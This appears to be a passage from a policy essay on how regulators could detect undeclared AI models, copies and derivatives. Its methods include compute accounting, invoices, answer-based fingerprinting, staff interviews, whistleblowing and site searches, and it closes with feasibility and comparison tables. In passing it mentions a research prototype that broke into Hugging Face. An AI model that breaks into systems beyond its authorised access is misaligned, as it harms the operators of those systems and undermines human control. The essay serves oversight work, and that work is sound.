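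Financial records last longer, because tax law usually makes companies keep their invoices for years. Training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 8 million chip-hours if the chips run at 35 per cent of their peak speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $16 million, and a 10^26 model costs about $160 million. An auditor should notice $160 million in the accounts of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, but $16 million would be easy to miss among failed experiments.

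Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to their main methods. They would also check whether a company's account of its work makes business sense, and give the example of a large AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Someone could forge the documents, but that is riskier if the bookkeepers can safely report it.

Other companies' records are harder for a developer to falsify than its own, because it would need their help. A regulator could cross-check reports about weights much as the OPCW does with chemical imports and exports. If Ferrymoor lists three partner sites for F5 and the cloud companies together list four, at least one report contains an error or omission. This check would require a law that makes hosts report too, and it can't reveal a copy on a drive that Ferrymoor keeps itself.

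### Identifying a model from its answers

An inspector can learn something about a publicly available model by using it. A language model chooses each word partly at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Two models may both answer a question sensibly but choose words with different probabilities, and the differences become visible over many answers.

Suppose Ferrymoor's declared model, asked to name a number between one and ten, answers seven in 62 per cent of its replies, while the service on Ferrymoor's website answers seven in 50 per cent. With 300 replies from each, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 300 comparisons. Combining a hundred such questions gives a much more reliable result at little cost.

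Researchers have used this approach on real services. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which Scher and Thiergart cite, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the answers of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. This is a strong result for the method, but its main weakness is that a service can differ because it runs a lower-precision version, adds hidden instructions to each question or uses a fine-tuned model. A mismatch gives an inspector a reason to question the company, but only sometimes means that there is an undeclared model.

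The inspector also needs access to the declared model to compare the service with it. Anyone can download an open-weight model. For a closed one, the company would have to let the inspector run the declared weights under supervision, or query them on a machine that both sides trust. An inspector without that access can still notice a service that performs far better than any model on the company's list.

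The same tests could reveal an undeclared copy. If a service run by a company that Ferrymoor never named gave the same answers as F5, Ferrymoor might have left out a partner, somebody might have taken the weights, or the service might be passing questions on to Ferrymoor's API. An inspector could check the last possibility by asking Ferrymoor for its API logs. Distilled models pick up some habits of the model they were distilled from, but so do models trained on web pages full of another model's writing, so a resemblance is weak evidence that one company used another's model.

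Baker and colleagues are sceptical of relying on tests of public products. A dishonest company might recognise the inspector's questions and answer them with a different model. The answers also reveal little about how the company made the model. Such tests can't be used on models that the public can't query, like the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, investigators of the attack on Khan Shaykhun could analyse the sarin only because somebody had used it.

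### Asking the staff

A frontier model takes many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in technical papers for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many others who might notice a secret model, such as data center technicians and suppliers. The GPT-4 figure also leaves out Microsoft's staff, although OpenAI trained the model on Microsoft's machines.

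If 287 people knew about an undeclared model and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94 per cent. If only five people knew about an undeclared copy, the chance would be about 5 per cent. In practice, people's decisions to report aren't independent, since a company that is hiding something will choose loyal staff and tell as few of them as it can. But far more people would still know about a model than about a copy, so staff are a much better source on missing models than on missing copies.

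Baker and colleagues would let employees privately see some of what their employer has declared, because an engineer can't know that a model is missing from a list she has never seen. They also want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, so that a meeting doesn't suggest that somebody has complained, and they suggest anonymous channels and financial rewards. Scher and Thiergart would also guarantee asylum to people who report their own government.

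Interviews could reveal that a model was left off the list even if no interviewee means to disclose it. An inspector might ask ten engineers separately which models they worked on last year and compare their answers with the list. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding the interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed scope to protect trade secrets. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

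Staff may be the best source of information about old models. An engineer who trained a model in 2023 may remember it after the company has deleted the logs, and may now work for a competitor. A regulator could ask former employees as well as current ones, if the law overrides any confidentiality agreement they signed when they left.

The EU's AI Office runs an online tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act confidentially, and anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. The office can now act on these reports. It can request information, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

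But a whistleblower can only report a breach of an existing duty. A Ferrymoor employee could tell the AI Office that the company had failed to give notice of a model it planned to sell in Europe. If the employee reported F5-R, which Ferrymoor built for its own researchers, the company could reply that it had no duty to notify anyone. A law requiring a full declaration would make the tool far more useful without any change to it.

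Baker and colleagues expect this kind of evidence to weaken if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people will know what a company has trained. They think some people would still be involved, for instance by running data centers or overseeing the systems. They also raise the possibility of training these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a company determined to cheat could remove that training.

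National intelligence agencies can look for undeclared models without a company's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than from its own work. But a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a model, and other governments may not believe its claim.

### Searching a site

Inspectors can find undeclared chips more easily than undeclared weights, because they can count the chips in a building and compare the serial numbers with the operator's list. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a facility's design for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Each extra cluster that inspectors find adds chips to the compute balance, which leaves more computing work to explain.

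Undeclared clusters are difficult to find. Satellite images show large buildings and cooling equipment but don't reliably distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues likewise regard inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

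Inspectors would have to search disks to find stored weights, looking for files that match a declared hash or very large files whose contents look like weights. A large site might have 100 petabytes of storage, which is enough for 50,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model. One machine reading two gigabytes a second would need more than a year and a half to read it all, while a hundred machines would need about six days. The inspectors couldn't recognise weights in an encrypted file without the key, so at some point they would depend on the company to explain what the file was.

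A search without warning would be more effective, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) shows how much delay states insist on. In a CWC challenge inspection, a state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them into the site, while the team watches what leaves by road. That delay is tolerable for artillery shells, but a company could delete model weights or send them elsewhere within minutes, so inspectors would have to secure the network connections and access logs before asking for anything else.

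A search also covers only the places inspectors enter. A rule that confines weights to authorised sites doesn't help them find a copy kept elsewhere, and there are too many possible places to search unless a former employee or supplier gives them an address.

### How soon the tests could be ready

Scher and Thiergart rate each of their methods for feasibility. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Their time estimates cover both designing a method and putting it into use.

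| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating a model's tests through a public API | Medium | Under 1 year |
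| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Keeping weights in the data center that trained them | Medium | 1–5 years |

The estimates assume that governments want this as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call that assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The estimates date from November 2024, but a government starting now should probably count the years from today, since no state has made that kind of effort. The rating for compute accounting also looks optimistic compared with the others. An operator could produce the accounts within a year, but inspectors would struggle to trust them without repeating parts of the training, which could take up to five years.

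Scher and Thiergart consider repeating tests through an API poorly suited to checking a rival state, whose best models probably wouldn't be open to the public. The method is more useful to a national regulator checking products on sale.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, or largely separate ways of checking the same rules. Three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) rely on people. They say states could use these three with relatively little preparation, but they give no dates. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

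The other three layers rely on hardware, namely security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around all three for now. Chips already in use may not be secure enough for the built-in features, and the researchers estimate that replacing four million of them would cost about $120 billion. The interception devices and sensors could be added to existing chips, but precise results might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

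All six layers are designed to check large-scale computing, not stored files. A government checking a declaration of existing models next year would rely mostly on staff, invoices and whatever logs the companies had kept. The last table compares the tests for each kind of omission, assuming the company gives inspectors the access each test requires.

| Test | Missing model | Missing copy | Missing derivative |
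|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Good for a new run that takes several per cent of capacity; poor for small or old runs | None, unless the copy serves a great many users | Poor; fine-tuning and distillation use too little computing |
| Training logs | Fair; other models' records may mention it | Fair where logs record every transfer of weights; otherwise none | Good where logs identify the source of the training data |
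| Spending and suppliers' records | Fair for large runs, including old ones | Fair for copies that a cloud company hosts; none for a private drive | Poor |
| Identifying a model from its answers | Fair for public services; none for internal models | Fair if another company offers the model publicly; otherwise none | Fair for public services, with many false alarms |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Good when many people worked on it, even years ago | Poor; very few people may know | Fair |
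| Site inspection | Poor for stored models; better for finding undeclared chips | Fair at listed sites; poor elsewhere | Poor; an unfamiliar file has to be identified first |
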